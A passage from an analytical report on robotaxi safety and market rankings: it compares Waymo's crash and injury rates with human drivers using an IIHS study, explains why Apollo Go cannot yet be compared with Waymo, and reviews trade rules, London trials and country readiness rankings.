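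|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| Total | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the total runs from 60 to 75 percent fewer crashes. The mix of cities hardly affects the result. Waymo drove more than half of its miles in Phoenix, while human drivers covered almost as many in Los Angeles as in Phoenix. If human drivers had divided their miles among the four areas as Waymo did, their rate would have been 3.84, and Waymo's would still be 67 percent lower.

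The judgement about which crashes to keep has a much larger effect. Before this step, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, which is more than the human rate. The researchers kept 17 percent of them. For Waymo's rate to match the human rate, they would have had to keep 203, or 55 percent. They may have misjudged some cases, but it is very unlikely that they misjudged enough to account for that difference.

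Teoh and colleagues call their method conservative, partly because the reports mention police in only 68 percent of the crashes the team rated as clearly reportable. But the reports also mention police in 16 percent of the crashes the team left out. Across all companies, the reports mention police in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 the team counted. Raising Waymo's rate in the same proportion would give about 1.45, still 64 percent below the human rate.

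Among places with a sizeable sample, the result is weakest in San Francisco. Waymo had 25 crashes there, and the 95 percent range for its rate is about 1.0 to 2.3, with the top just below the human figure. The human figure includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city, where traffic is denser, so a comparison within the city might favour Waymo more.

Waymo's advantage came largely from hitting other vehicles less often. Its cars rear-ended another vehicle in only two of the two-vehicle crashes, a rate 91 percent lower than for human drivers. Other drivers rear-ended a Waymo 13 times, which was a 40 percent lower rate, but the confidence interval just includes no difference.

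### Injuries, deaths and empty cars

Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. In another seven crashes, the reports did not state whether anyone was hurt. If all seven caused injuries, the reduction would be 72 percent.

Part of this reduction is unrelated to driving skill, because the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes and fewer people could get hurt. Fewer injuries are still a benefit, but Teoh and colleagues note that robotaxis could reduce or reverse it if they add traffic. If Waymo's cars drove empty as often during the study as they did in California in the third quarter of 2026, they had about 2.5 crashes per million miles with a rider, which is closer to the human rate but still about 40 percent below it. This comparison is harsh on Waymo because human taxi drivers also drive empty between customers.

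The study can't show whether Waymo prevents deaths. Human drivers had one fatal crash involvement for every 45 million miles, so at the same rate, about 1.1 would be expected in 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of the same result.

The data also end in 2024, before Waymo took passengers onto freeways and expanded to most of its current cities, so they exclude the conditions in which its cars drove into construction zones in 2026. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo did much better than this average, which is the relevant comparison for public health, but the study did not compare Waymo with a careful, sober driver.

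### Waymo's own research

Waymo's staff reached similar conclusions in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They found that over 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 79 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo said the IIHS study validated this analysis.

The two studies handle unreported crashes differently. People fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries, so Waymo's researchers add an estimate of the missing crashes to the human total. This is reasonable but assumes that unreported human crashes resemble the minor ones that robotaxi companies have to report. Teoh and colleagues instead removed minor robotaxi crashes.

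The agreement between the two studies is more reassuring about their methods than about their data. Teoh and colleagues took the mileage from Waymo's own paper, and the crash descriptions come from reports that companies submit to NHTSA. The study periods also largely overlap. If Waymo had overstated its mileage, both studies would be wrong in the same direction, though nothing suggests that it did.

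Waymo also keeps a running tally online, where it claims 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries (95 percent) and 841 fewer with any injury (82 percent) than human drivers would have had. These numbers imply about three serious-injury crashes instead of 58, and about 185 injury crashes instead of 1,026. The much larger total makes the overall injury result more reliable than in either study, but Waymo chose the benchmarks itself.

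The Drive's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Crash Less Often Than Human Drivers* presents the limits of the data as the main lesson of the IIHS study. Teoh and colleagues partly agree. They say that reading individual crash reports is unsustainable as fleets grow, and they want NHTSA to require monthly mileage for each location, with driverless and supervised miles reported separately.

### Why Apollo Go and Waymo have no comparable crash rates

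Baidu publishes the distance Apollo Go has driven but not its crash data. According to Baidu, Apollo Go had driven more than 240 million kilometres (about 149 million miles) without a driver by August 2026. This is three times the distance in the IIHS study, and more than enough for a useful estimate of the crash rate if Baidu released a list of crashes with their severity.

Robin Li's claim that robotaxis are about ten times as safe as human drivers, even if correct, does not show that Apollo Go is safer than Waymo, whose cars had about a third of the human crash rate in the IIHS study. Li may have meant deaths or injuries rather than crashes, and Chinese drivers on Chinese roads are a different comparison group.

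A list of crashes would not be enough to compare the two services fairly. Apollo Go's crash rate would partly reflect its remote drivers, whereas Waymo's remote staff mostly give advice. NHTSA's database does not distinguish between these two kinds of help. Smith also found that the roads in Wuhan and San Francisco differ, so the comparison would have to match the roads as well as the distance driven.

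Cruise's crash history shows why Waymo's result does not apply to other companies. In the IIHS data, Cruise had 41 reportable driverless crashes and Waymo had 64, but the researchers had no usable mileage for Cruise, so they could not tell whether it was much more dangerous than Waymo or about as safe.

If the index scores transparency, its safety factor can show whether outsiders can check a company's claims. Waymo would deserve a high mark for disclosing mileage and crashes and a lower one for remote assistance, since it refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often its staff help. Apollo Go would get some credit for disclosing mileage and little for crashes. But the law requires some of Waymo's disclosures, so a company that moved from China to California would score better without changing its cars or its attitude to disclosure. The score would still have some value for investors,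 because a company with a documented record has an easier time with insurers and new regulators.

### Separate home markets and London

Apollo Go and Waymo, the top two in the July ranking, had no city in common. One reason is a rule on connected cars (those that exchange data with outside networks), which the US Commerce Department adopted in January 2025. From model year 2027, the rule bans the sale of such cars if their communications or automated-driving software comes from companies under Chinese or Russian control. The ban extends to communications hardware from model year 2030.

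On that timetable, the software ban already covers 2027 models on sale in late 2026. Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide would therefore need special permission to build an American service on new cars with their own software. The rule is aimed at software and electronics, and Waymo's Chinese-made Ojai vans use Waymo's own driving system.

Waymo does not operate in China. It would face barriers there too, because China allows only licensed domestic companies to map roads in detail, and Waymo's cars rely on such maps. The two companies have therefore not had to compete for customers as they grew, so Apollo Go's lead in the index is not evidence that passengers prefer it.

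London may be the first place where riders can choose between Apollo Go and Waymo. iNews24 reported in September that both companies were testing there. EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026) reports that Apollo Go's trials began in the north-western borough of Brent on July 28 with safety staff on board. Lyft is to run the ride marketplace and daily operations, while Baidu supplies RT6 cars and technical support. The driverless rides planned for 2027 still need approval and have no launch date. Baidu widened its test area in the third quarter, according to Yang.

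Safety would be easier to compare if both companies operated in the same city. Their cars would face the same weather, traffic and reporting rules, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government demand safety information from authorised companies. But small fleets would take a long time to show a difference. Suppose one company had Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles and the other had twice that rate. Each would need to drive about 9 million miles to have an even chance of showing a statistically significant difference. If each had 100 cars that drove as much as Waymo's do in California, this would take about a year and a half.

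Prices, waiting times and reliability would show up much sooner. Apollo Go could also get customers through Uber's app without having a well-known brand of its own, while Waymo has built its American business mainly on its own app.

### Countries instead of companies

In August 2026 eCarsTrade, an online marketplace for car dealers, ranked 15 countries by how ready they were for self-driving cars. China came first and the United States second, followed by Singapore, Germany and the United Arab Emirates, according to Sina. New Zealand and Canada were at the bottom.

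eCarsTrade combined robotaxi deployment with road infrastructure, law and public opinion. For deployment, it counted only robotaxis that were already carrying paying passengers and ignored pilots, announcements and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. This resembles the index's preference for present business over plans. For public opinion, it used a survey and 76 discussions on Reddit, where American users argued about blocked streets and whether a car with remote help is truly driverless.

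A country can rank high with little or no robotaxi service if it does well on the other criteria. Germany came fourth because it was the first country to pass a law allowing Level 4 cars on public roads, although it had hardly any robotaxis. Singapore scored highest for its roads, with 6.7 points out of 7. The United States scored 5.6 for its roads and China 4.8, but China had more than 3 million charging points, compared with nearly 200,000 in the United States.

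The ride figures in the ranking are weaker evidence of China's lead than they seem, because they compare a running total for China with an annual rate for the United States. eCarsTrade credited China with more than 17 million rides and the United States with about 500,000 a week, or 26 million a year. At that pace, American robotaxis would provide more rides in eight months than China's had in several years. The Chinese figure also matches the total that Apollo Go alone had reached by late 2025, so it probably leaves out Pony.ai and WeRide. Sina pointed out that Apollo Go had since passed 22 million rides and concluded that China's real lead was even larger, but this has the same flaw. Internet Info Agency's *China's Robotaxi Orders Top 17 Million; 5G Coverage Reaches 96% of Population* (2026) also used the older total.

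Both rankings put a Chinese entry first, but neither confirms the other. Chargers, mobile networks and road surfaces help every robotaxi company in a country, whereas the index compares what individual companies have done with such conditions. A country could have excellent roads and laws but no company worth investing in.

Counterpoint Research's *Global Leaders in Robotaxis* (2026) is closer to the index. It appeared on June 16, one day before the index, and covers seven companies: Waymo, Zoox, Tesla, Apollo Go, WeRide, Pony.ai and Didi. It examines their strategy, technology and partnerships, but only partnerships are a factor in the index. Without a technology factor, an index can rank a company with a large service and ordinary software above one with a better system and few customers.

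Counterpoint also assesses ride-hailing platforms such as Uber, Lyft, Bolt and Grab, which are not on the July list. Uber works with at least six developers of self-driving systems, including Waymo and Apollo Go, and offered autonomous rides in eight cities by October, according to Huxiu. It could gain from robotaxis whichever developer leads.
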